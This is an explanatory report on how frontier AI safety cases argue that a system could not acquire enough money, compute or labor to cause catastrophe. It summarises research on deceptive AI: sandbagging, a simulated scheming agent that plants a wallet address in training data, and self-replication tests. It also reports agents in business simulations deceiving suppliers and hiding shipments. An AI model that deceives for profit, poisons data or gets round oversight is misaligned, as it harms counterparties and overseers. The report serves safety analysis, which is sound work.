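# Resource-gated, access-gated and skill-gated harms in inability arguments

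## Inability arguments and the claim that an AI could not acquire enough resources

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and offshore installations. Around 2024, researchers began adapting them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that leading developers have since added safety cases to their safety policies.

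Much of the vocabulary comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). In its scheme, the developer of an AI system writes the safety case, and an evaluator such as a regulator or an industry committee judges it. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use, called the deployment window, is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. The paper defines a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

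An inability argument is the part of a safety case which argues that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Clymer and colleagues explain it with a robber and a diamond. If the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, nobody needs to guard the diamond. If the robber is an adult in jail, the diamond is safe only as long as the jail holds, and a developer who relies on similar restrictions is making a control argument. An inability argument therefore has to hold without any of the developer's restrictions, in every setting where the system could realistically end up.

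Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) used an inability argument for the worked template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* because they regard it as the simplest and best understood type of safety case argument. It is also the most common type, though it often goes unstated. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, notes in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who cites a capability evaluation as proof of safety is already making an inability argument.

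### The standard structure

The work begins with a red team, a group whose job is to think like an attacker. The team lists the ways users, or the AI system itself, could cause an unacceptable outcome if the system had no restrictions. Clymer and colleagues' illustrative list includes terrorists asking a chatbot for a detailed bioweapon recipe, and AI systems surviving and copying themselves on the internet at a profit until they have built up large financial resources.

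Nobody can safely try out such a strategy, so the red team designs proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategy either. For the bioweapon, the example is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. For the money-making strategy, it is opening an account unaided on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. A system that cannot open the account is unlikely to make a lot of money through a browser, but opening it does not show that a system could support itself.

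Next the developer has to show that the system fails the proxy tasks, and failure is much harder to establish than success. A model may do badly because the testers prompted it clumsily or because it is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). The developer therefore fine-tunes the model, training it further on human demonstrations of the task, and checks whether it still fails. This assumes that fine-tuning reliably draws out whatever ability the model has. It might not if the model can do the task by a method the demonstrations never use, if the demonstrations are too few or too alike, or if a sufficiently advanced model resists the training. Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet understand these conditions well.

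The last two premises are that the system remains incapable throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or people modify it, and that the red team is roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the AI systems are. The second is harder to defend because any red team will miss something, particularly future improvements in scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software that people wrap around a model to let it plan and use tools. The suggested remedy is a margin of safety, in which the developer shows that the system also fails considerably easier versions of the dangerous task.

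Goemans and colleagues worked out the structure of an inability argument in detail for cyberattacks. They define each risk by an attacker, a method and a target, and focus on the easiest combinations, reasoning that a system that cannot help with those will probably not help with harder ones. In their main example, the attacker is a technical non-expert trying to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The inability claim holds if the AI cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. They end by asking how a developer could know that the list of risks is complete, and suggest that this may be the core difficulty for frontier AI safety cases.

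### Inability to scheme and inability to do harm

"Could not cause harm even if it tried" runs together two things that a system might be unable to do. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, pulled them apart. By scheming they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They break the risk into three factors:

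P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will scheme)

In a scheming inability argument, the developer argues that the first factor is small because the system does not understand its situation, or cannot reason about it, well enough to hide its aims and wait for an opportunity. A harm inability argument concerns the third factor. The developer grants that the system might scheme but argues that it could not cause the harm even if no one tried to stop it. The middle factor belongs to arguments about alignment, which Balesni and colleagues thought too immature to support a safety case. Harm inability can be absolute or limited to one setting. For instance, a superhumanly persuasive model could not persuade anyone if its only job were to sort inputs into categories.

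They also tried both arguments on an invented example, and both failed. An AI company wants to use an agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, to build training datasets for other models. The agent can do tasks that take a research engineer six to eight hours. It does well on most tests of openly visible scheming reasoning, and people will not always monitor its reasoning while it works, so the company cannot argue scheming inability. To test harm inability, the testers simulate an attack in which the agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet and inserts the address into a small share of the invoices in a dataset, so that a model trained on the data will later misdirect payments. The attack succeeds about half the time, so the company has to rely on control measures instead. After three rounds of redesign, it reduces the estimated chance of a successful attack to 0.75%.

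### Inability claims in 2026

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments first, then move to others as systems improved. They rated inability arguments strong on practicality but weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work could probably also replicate itself online at a profit. The AI Security Institute advised that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger thresholds.

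In cybersecurity, at least one developer can no longer argue inability and needs control measures instead. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its model Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing it from step to step. No earlier OpenAI model had triggered the safeguards attached to that level, according to *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. OpenAI responded with control measures, making Astra less ready to comply with harmful requests and monitoring its activity.

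Anthropic has only partly abandoned the inability argument in biology. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, says that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic still holds, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a novel one. It makes a similar claim about automated AI research, judging the model to be well below its own researchers and engineers.

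Inability is also still used as one part of a larger case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims in its argument about misaligned models. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and most of the others concern how likely misalignment is and how well the company's mitigations would contain it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a comparable layering of sandboxes, alignment tests, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Full safety cases remain some way off, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star". In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robotics firm that wants a frontier model to write its product code. They found that such a firm could use a safety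 case for the model as part of its own safety case, but developers do not currently make these available.

### A ceiling on what the system could acquire

As capability tests become less reassuring, arguments based on a model's limited resources become more attractive. A model may be able to plan an attack but lack the money to carry it out. An acquisition-based inability claim is the claim that a system could not obtain more than a stated amount of money, compute or human labor. For example, suppose a developer gives a model a browser, a payment account and a month to make as much money as it can, and the best run ends with $4,000. Allowing generously for better scaffolding and more time, the developer claims that the model could not earn or hold more than $100,000 during the deployment window.

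The idea is closely related to the money-making strategy on the 2024 list, where accumulating funds was one dangerous strategy among several. In an acquisition-based claim, every strategy depends on doing so. A route is one particular way of bringing about a harm, with its own list of required inputs. If R is the most that the system could obtain and c is the least that any route to catastrophe requires, then R < c rules out every route at once.

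This approach would appeal to someone writing a safety case for three reasons, though how far they hold depends on premises that need separate examination, above all that the system would have to acquire what it uses. One measurement seems to cover bioweapons, cyberattacks and much else, whereas the standard structure needs separate proxy tasks for each strategy. The approach also seems to ease the worry that the list of strategies is incomplete, because a strategy the red team never thought of would still cost something, though the developer then needs a reason to believe that no unlisted route costs less than c. Finally, dollars form a continuous scale, so the margin of safety is the gap between R and c.

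The claim that an AI could not acquire enough resources depends on the difference between a capability and an affordance. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) define a system's capabilities as what it can do under ideal conditions, when it has sufficient resources and testers have drawn out its best performance. They define affordances as the resources and opportunities for acting on the world that are available to the system in its setting, and permissions as the authorizations to use those affordances. For example, the ability to negotiate a contract is a capability, a company account from which the model can pay the supplier is an affordance, and a rule that lets it spend up to $500 without a manager's approval is a permission. Affordances can change what a deployed system achieves while the model stays the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of an external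 service that executes an operation the model could otherwise only describe.

The standard inability argument concerns a system's capabilities and assumes that it has ample affordances. Clymer and colleagues ask whether the system would still be harmless on an unmonitored server with substantial computing power. In an acquisition-based claim, the developer assumes that the system starts with little, measures its ability to earn, rent and hire, and infers a limit on the affordances it could acquire. This claim is weaker because it covers only what the system gets for itself. If a user gives the system a budget, its affordances grow even though its ability to earn money has not changed.

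A system's affordances can also change over time. Operators may widen its role after launch, so its initial restrictions are incomplete evidence of its later limits, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances. Balesni and colleagues argue that the closer a system comes to acting autonomously, the harder it is for a safety case to show inability from missing affordances, since the system might obtain them without the deployer intending it. A good acquisition test addresses that last worry directly. It is less useful for their imagined dataset agent, which needed no starting capital or open internet connection because the company had already given it the job of preparing the data.

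Money is one of six inputs that a harmful plan may need. It buys goods, services and other people's time. Compute is the processing power that runs the system, its copies or its tools. Human labor is work that people do for the system, whether or not they know who they are working for. Physical access is the ability to reach or handle a place, a machine or a material. A privileged position consists of permissions, credentials or trust that let the holder act where outsiders cannot. Scarce expertise is skill that few people have, and some of it can be learned only through practice.

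The claim that an AI could not acquire enough resources sets a limit only on its money, compute and labor. Whether that limit rules out a catastrophic harm depends on the harm's limiting input, the one whose absence stops an actor who has plenty of everything else. The limit can rule out harms for which that input is money, compute or labor, but it leaves open those for which the obstacle is access, position or skill.

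## What makes an input the limit on a harm

An input limits a route to harm if the route would still fail when the actor has only its real amount of that input but unlimited amounts of everything else. An analyst can test each input this way in turn.

A burglar plans to open a vault with a $5,000 drill and the alarm code, but has only $200 and no code. The code is limiting because the burglar would set off the alarm without it, even with unlimited money. Money is also limiting because $200 would not buy the drill, even if the burglar had the code. A route can therefore have several limiting inputs, and the vault's owner can block this one by keeping either input out of reach. If the burglar had both the drill and the code, nothing would be limiting and the burglar could open the vault.

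The burglar may spend the granted money on the plan but not to obtain the input being tested, so bribing a guard for the code does not count. A rich burglar might well try this in practice, but whether one input can be used to obtain another is a separate question.

The route requires an amount r of each input, and the actor has an amount x of it. If no input can replace another, an input is limiting whenever x < r, and the route is open only if x ≥ r for every input.

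The result of the test depends on the person and the plan, because x depends on the actor and r on the route. A night guard who already knows the code lacks only the drill, and a manager with a key to the vault needs neither. Similarly, "this harm is skill-gated" is shorthand for saying that the actors being considered would fail on the routes being considered for lack of scarce expertise, even if they had plenty of everything else.

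Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes two invented attackers who show how much the actor matters. One is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months with access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000. The other is a group of five criminals with at least $50,000, some fluency with AI tools and little knowledge of their target, who want a payoff within a week. Both could be labeled "moderately capable", but an AI model that supplied only domain knowledge would help the criminals a good deal and the researcher, who already has that knowledge, only a little.

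When a person misuses a model, the actor is the person and the model together. Whatever the model contributes is available to the actor, so an input that limits what the person can do alone may not limit what the pair can do.

### When one input can replace another

So far the inputs have been like the ingredients of a recipe, where extra flour does not make up for missing eggs. Suppose a plan needs 100 AI chips and 10 people, and an actor has 1,000 chips and 4 people. That is ten times the chips required and 0.4 times the people. If chips and people cannot replace each other, the scarcest input sets the result:

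output = min(chips ÷ 100, people ÷ 10) = min(10, 0.4) = 0.4

The plan succeeds only if output reaches 1, so it fails, and more chips would not help. Economists call this minimum rule a Leontief production function.

At the other extreme, chips can do anything people can do, for example by running more copies of a model. If the two inputs have equal weight, output is their average, (10 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 5.2. The plan succeeds easily because the surplus of chips makes up for the shortage of people.

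Most cases lie somewhere between these two. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input takes the place of another: it is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is zero under the minimum rule and infinite when the inputs are perfectly interchangeable. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula that covers the whole range:

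F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K and L are the two inputs, and γ is the weight on K. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of one input limits output, however much of the other an actor adds. If σ is 1 or more, output has no limit as long as the actor can keep adding one input and has some of the other. If σ is above 1, the actor can also produce output without one of the inputs.

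In the plan with the chips, if the weights are equal and σ is 0.5, output with 4 people approaches 0.8 as the number of chips grows but never reaches 1, so labor is limiting. With 6 people, the ceiling rises to 1.2 and 300 chips are enough to complete the plan, so labor is scarce but not limiting. If σ is 2 instead, an actor with 4 people needs 188 chips, and an actor with 400 chips needs no people. To show that a shortage blocks a route, a developer therefore has to show that the inputs replace each other poorly and that the shortage is large enough.

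Measuring σ is difficult even where records exist. Whitfill and Wu estimated it for research at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations of those firms from 2014 to 2024. They wanted to know whether a shortage of compute would hold back AI systems that improve AI. When they measured compute as raw processing power, they got σ = 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes. When they measured it as the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, they got −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for the minimum rule.

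The two answers differ because processing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier experiments became more expensive as models grew. Both estimates rely on rough data. For instance, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab's research compute was always one third of its training compute. Still, their result is a good reason not to name inputs too broadly. "Compute" may look easy to replace when the route requires one very large training run, and "access" is too vague when the route requires an administrator account on a particular network.

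Inputs may also replace each other in one step of a plan and not in the next. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI research as a large set of tasks with an elasticity between 0 and 1, so that progress on some tasks cannot fully make up for neglect of others. Compute can take over some of the tasks, but a share remains that only humans can do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, likewise expect human labor to hold back research if AI agents can help with only some parts of it. They also give a neat example of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows

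1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A can never exceed A₁, however efficient the second process becomes. The gains from improving the second process shrink towards zero, and further progress has to come from the first. The same can be true of a harmful plan. If a model speeds up the planning a thousandfold but someone still has to carry equipment into a building, the carrying limits how fast the plan can be completed.

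Cunningham and colleagues think it is not obvious how researchers, AI capabilities and experimental compute combine, even in AI research, where firms keep accounts. There is much less data on catastrophic plans, so a developer is unlikely to have a trustworthy estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs, for any of them. The developer would do better to go through each plan step by step and ask what could replace each input.

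### Several routes to one harm

Blocking one route to a harm does not prevent it if others remain open. Safety engineers use fault-tree analysis to keep track of these routes. A standard text is the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published.

A fault tree starts from an unwanted result, the top event, and works back to the basic events that could produce it. The branches meet at two main kinds of gate, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if all the events below it occur, and an OR gate does so if any one of them occurs. A cut set is a group of basic events that together guarantee the top event, and it is minimal if removing any event breaks the guarantee. *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems* (Vatn, 2011) also defines a path set, which is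 a group of events such that the top event cannot occur if none of them does.

In a fault tree for an inability argument, the top event is the harm, and each basic event is "the actor has enough of this input". Each route to the harm is a minimal cut set, because the actor needs every input in the set and no others. The routes meet at an OR gate, because any one of them is enough to cause the harm. The developer is looking for a path set, which is a group of inputs whose absence blocks every route.

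Here is an invented example. A harm has two routes:

- Route A needs $10 million and 20 people.
- Route B needs one administrator account and two days of expert work.

Suppose the developer has good evidence that its model could not obtain more than $1 million. That closes route A, which costs $10 million, but route B costs almost nothing and would stay open even if the ceiling were $10,000. The lowest cost of any route, c, is therefore close to zero, and the ceiling R is not below it. A developer who considered only route A would set c at $10 million and report a tenfold margin of safety.

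The two lists have no inputs in common, so closing both routes means denying the actor at least one input from each. The developer could rely on a shortage of money or people to close route A, and on a missing account or missing expertise to close route B. If both routes also required the same cryptographic signing key, keeping that key safe would block the harm completely.

Route B's limiting input also depends on the actor. An expert administrator has both the skill and the position, and so needs no help. A model with expert skill but no account lacks the position, and a junior employee with an account lacks the skill. If the employee uses the model, the pair has both, although someone assessing each separately would have concluded that the route was closed.

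Fault trees usually treat an event as either happening or not, so they cannot directly represent partial substitution. An analyst can get around this by listing each workable combination as a separate route. If extra software worth $5 million could do the work of 10 people on route A, then $15 million and 10 people is another route. With many possible substitutions, the list soon grows long, and the analyst becomes more likely to overlook a cheap route.

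An acquisition-based claim covers money, compute and human labor together, so it can rule out a harm even when different routes to that harm are limited by different resources. One route may need too much money and another too many people. The claim fails if even one route needs no more of each resource than the system could get.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) already uses part of this reasoning. It starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to "threat scenarios", causal pathways that might produce them. As with an OR gate, a model reaches the "high" risk threshold if its deployment could substantially contribute to any one of these scenarios. Meta acknowledges that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

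For loss of control, where people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system, Meta concentrates on two safeguards instead of trying to list every possible catastrophe. These are the ability to evaluate a system before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta reasons that many pathways have to get past the same few control mechanisms. This is close to a search for a path set, but a path set would have to block every pathway, and one that avoids both safeguards would remain open. A ceiling on money has the same weakness, since an unlisted route may be cheap.

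### Existing ways of dividing the inputs

People who certify the security of smartcards, network devices and other products judge how hard an attack would be by scoring what the attacker needs. Under Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation manual for an international security standard, evaluators rate an attack on five factors and add up the points to get its "attack potential".

| Factor | Points |
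|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 3 more for each of the next three months and 2 more for each of the two after that, which makes 17 at six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
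| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

The window of opportunity is the amount of access the attacker needs, in time or in samples of the product. A total of 0 to 9 points means an attacker with "basic" potential could carry out the attack. A total of 10 to 13 requires "enhanced-basic" potential, 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and anything above 24 "beyond high". The evaluator scores each attack scenario separately, and one successful attack can be enough for a product to fail. For example, if the maker claims resistance to attackers of high potential and a 21-point attack works, the product fails.

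Adding points always lets a surplus on one factor offset a shortage on another. An attack that takes a layman more than six months with public information, standard equipment and unlimited access scores 19. An attack that takes a team of experts with critical inside knowledge a day, with the same equipment and access, also scores 19 (8 for expertise and 11 for knowledge). Both count as moderate. But an AI agent that can run for a year and knows nothing confidential could attempt only the first, while a team of insiders with one day could attempt only the second. The total helps rank attacks by difficulty, but anyone making an inability argument also has to identify which input the actor lacks.

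The manual acknowledges that adding the scores is a simplification. It notes that the factors can replace one another "in varying degrees", and that its point values have no mathematical proof and may need adjusting. It also departs from simple addition in a few places. If the window of opportunity is "none", the attack is impossible whatever the other scores, as when an attacker needs two weeks of undetected access to a building that guards patrol regularly. Several proficient people still count as proficient, not expert, and score 3. A product's maker may also describe the assumed attacker factor by factor instead of giving one overall level, which preserves information that a sum loses.

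The factors also have no fixed weights relative to each other. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, compares the general method with the smartcard version, which scores an attack once for working it out and once for carrying it out. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices*, guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, also adds the points from the two phases. In the general method, time can contribute up to 19 points and expertise up to 8. For smartcards the maximums are 16 and 13, so expertise counts for much more relative to time.

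Zhang's taxonomy rates an attacker separately on six attributes: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful domain, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Most attributes have five tiers, and the taxonomy does not combine them into a total. The graduate researcher, for example, is in the lowest tier for money and organization but the second highest for time.

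The routes in the invented example can be described in the same terms. Route A requires an organization of 12 to 30 people and the highest financial tier, which starts at $10 million. Route B requires a few days, the skill to work independently, and the "privileged" tier of infrastructure, which includes administrator rights. An actor can follow a route if it reaches the required tier on every attribute, which is the minimum rule again. Zhang proposes no such rule and argues that no single tier should determine an actor's overall risk. That is reasonable for an overall profile, but one low tier can be enough to rule an actor out of a particular route.

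Zhang also separates what an actor already controls (infrastructure) from what it could still acquire (financial capacity). An acquisition-based claim needs this distinction because a ceiling on future purchases does not limit what the actor has at the start. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, and the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. If those figures are right, the September 11 attacks and nearly all of the European plots fell below the $1 million ceiling, so the ceiling alone would not have ruled them out.

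The infrastructure scale is less helpful because an actor in a higher tier may lack something that a lower tier offers. The second tier covers university laboratories, regulated materials and administrator rights, and the third covers facilities that the actor owns. Physical access and privileged position are specific to a place or a system. The criminal group is in the third tier and the graduate researcher is in the second, but only the researcher can walk into the university laboratory.

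Few developers describe their assumed attackers in this much detail. Zhang surveyed twelve developers' safety policies in April 2026 and found that many relied on labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The AI company Magic was an exception. Its policy specifies skill, time and money by describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in compute.

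Meta's framework is vaguer about the attacker but lists several barriers separately. Its evaluators may consider monetary cost and also whether an actor could overcome other obstacles, such as access to compute, restricted materials or laboratory facilities. The framework gives no formula for trading one against another, so a cheap attack that requires a restricted material does not automatically count as easy. The three schemes correspond only loosely to the six inputs:

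| Input | Common Criteria | Zhang | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No separate factor | Financial capacity | Monetary cost |
| Compute | Part of equipment | Part of infrastructure | Access to compute |
| Human labor | No separate factor | Organizational capacity | Type of group in some scenarios |
| Physical access | Window of opportunity | Part of infrastructure | Restricted materials, laboratory facilities |
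| Privileged position | Partly under knowledge of the target | Part of infrastructure | Not on the list of barriers |
| Scarce expertise | Specialist expertise | Technical sophistication, domain knowledge | Skill level in some scenarios |

Common Criteria and Zhang also count time, which is not one of the six inputs. Time determines how much an actor can get out of those inputs. Twenty person-months of work may take twenty people one month or two people ten months, so labor that limits an actor under a short deadline may not under a long one. In a safety case, the deployment window sets the deadline.

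Privileged position fits worst in all three schemes. Common Criteria gives points for what insiders know but has no factor for what their permissions let them do, and Meta's examples of barriers do not include permissions. Zhang includes administrator rights, but in the same tier as a laboratory bench. None of the three would clearly show why route B stays open to an actor with very little money.

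## Harms limited by money, compute or human labor

When money, compute or labor limits a harm, an upper limit on how much a system could acquire may be enough to rule the harm out, depending on how the damage grows with the amount used.

### Threshold harms and proportional harms

A threshold harm requires a minimum amount of spending, and an actor who spends less causes no damage. For example, if one way of causing a harm requires a $10 million factory, a system that could obtain at most $100,000 cannot cause the harm that way, because a half-built factory produces nothing. This conclusion would hold even if the developer had underestimated the amount the system could obtain by a factor of 50.

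A proportional harm grows with every dollar spent. In telephone fraud, more money buys more calls, which reach more victims. If each dollar causes k dollars of damage, a system with a spending ceiling of R dollars can still cause harm, but at most kR dollars of it. Suppose a developer counts $1 billion of damage as a catastrophe, in line with the definition Clymer and colleagues use, and the ceiling is $100,000. The developer then has to show that k is below 10,000. A fraud that costs its victims $50 for every dollar spent would cause at most $5 million of damage. Self-spreading malware might reach $1 billion, because each infected machine infects others at no further cost to the attacker.

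Most of that $5 million ends up with the fraudster, who can spend it on more calls. A ceiling on harm is therefore too low if it leaves out the proceeds of the fraud.

The ceiling has to cover all copies of a system together, because their harms can add up. A proportional harm that is tolerable from one copy may be catastrophic from a thousand. In business email compromise, for example, fraudsters pose as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines a single scheme that cost a company millions, and cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion in losses from such scams in 2023. Threshold harms add up only if the copies can pool their funds, in which case a hundred copies with $100,000 each could buy the $10 million factory.

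Few real thresholds are as sharp as the factory's. A project that usually costs $10 million might succeed once in 200 attempts on a budget of $100,000, through luck or an unnoticed shortcut. That 0.5% chance is five times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable risk. In a safety case, the cost c of a route should be the amount of spending below which success is acceptably unlikely, which may be far less than the average cost.

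Some harms depend little on spending. Puri notes that the severity of mass surveillance or a drone swarm attack increases directly with scale, while someone using AI to design a deadly pathogen might need very little compute to cause a catastrophe. A ceiling on compute would limit the surveillance but not the pathogen design. If anything stops the pathogen's designer, it is the lack of another input, such as a laboratory.

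### Estimating a ceiling on money

To accumulate money, a system has to open accounts, earn income and keep the accounts working. A developer can test these abilities separately, take the best results and add a margin for better scaffolding, more time and more copies.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the first of these abilities in RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require of new customers and buying compute from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models did best at obtaining money and compute but struggled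 to copy themselves onto the new machines and to keep their access.

The models still have trouble with the late steps of self-replication, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about that risk. But this doesn't support an acquisition-based claim, which depends on the system being bad at obtaining money and compute.

AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that a model which passes them might fail at the real task. A real attempt would also have to succeed at several steps in a row. If there were five independent steps, each with a 60% success rate, an attempt would succeed about 8% of the time. But a system that could make 30 independent attempts would have a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The overall chance of success therefore depends heavily on what happens after a failure. If a bank blocks every later application after one bad one, the overall chance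 is closer to 8%.

Most of the evidence on whether models can earn money comes from tests in which a model runs a small business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine, $500 and a daily fee of $2. The model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Another AI model wrote the suppliers' replies, a formula generated the customers' purchases, and a second agent stood in for the person who would fill the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

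Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. Its worst run made no sales and ended at $476. In another bad run, the model acted as if its stock had arrived when it hadn't, failed to fill the machine, declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee.

Backlund and Petersson presented the benchmark partly as a test of acquiring capital, but net worth is an awkward measure of that because it includes unsold stock, which a system could not easily use to pay for something harmful. Among the runs of the two best models, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth. The score also leaves out the cost of running the model, which typically processed about 25 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in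 each run.

Average results can also mislead. A model that earns $10,000 in one run and loses everything in the next four is a poor manager for most commercial purposes, but the $10,000 run matters most in an inability argument. Many copies could try, and only the successful ones would need to keep running.

Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, later made it harder. The new version, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year, includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds, and counts only the money in the account at the end. On its leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182. Epoch AI, a research group, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times the best model's result.

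In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol earned an average of $14,428 over six runs, Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than its predecessor Opus 5. All three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Dishonesty can be profitable, and an inability argument has to assume that the system would use it, so a developer who tests only honest trading may set the ceiling on the system's earnings too low.

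A developer then has to extrapolate from the test to the deployment window, and the choice of method can matter more than the measurement. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about $15,500 in a simulated year. If it earned the same amount each year, it would have about $45,500 after three years. If it multiplied its money by the same factor each year, it would have about $15 million. Steady earnings are much more plausible for one vending machine, which can serve a limited number of customers. But a system that reinvests its profits could expand to more machines. A hundred copies with a machine each would also earn $1.5 million in the first year, if someone gave them $50,000 to start.

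Running several machines at once is harder, however. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on a distributed network of vending machines, where every restocking trip costs money and warehouse stock can't be sold until someone puts it on the shelves. Four of the five did worse than a simple rule-based inventory-control program.

Trials with real money have gone worse than the simulations. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that Claudius, a modified version of Claude, ran in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it newer models, better tools and an AI manager, and had it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

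Anthropic changed the models and the tools at about the same time, so it is unclear from the trial how much each contributed. But Anthropic counted the new procedures among the most effective changes, which is a reason to leave a generous margin for scaffolding. People still did much of the work: they approved every purchase, filled the shelves and stopped Claudius and its manager from signing an illegal contract for onion futures.

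Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar shopkeeper with a starting balance of $1,000. It bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to the technology news site Futurism. Andon Labs' AI-run store in San Francisco had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

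The most direct test so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models choose and run their own businesses in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. One that offered same-day funeral programs made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

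The test was not designed to find the most a model could earn, so this result does not show that the ceiling is near zero. Many sound businesses lose money in their first 77 hours. The rules also banned cold outreach, including spam and ordinary sales calls. GPT-6.2 Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service, so its result partly reflects what it was willing to do. Andon Labs supplied each business with a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, so the test did not measure whether a model could get these for itself.

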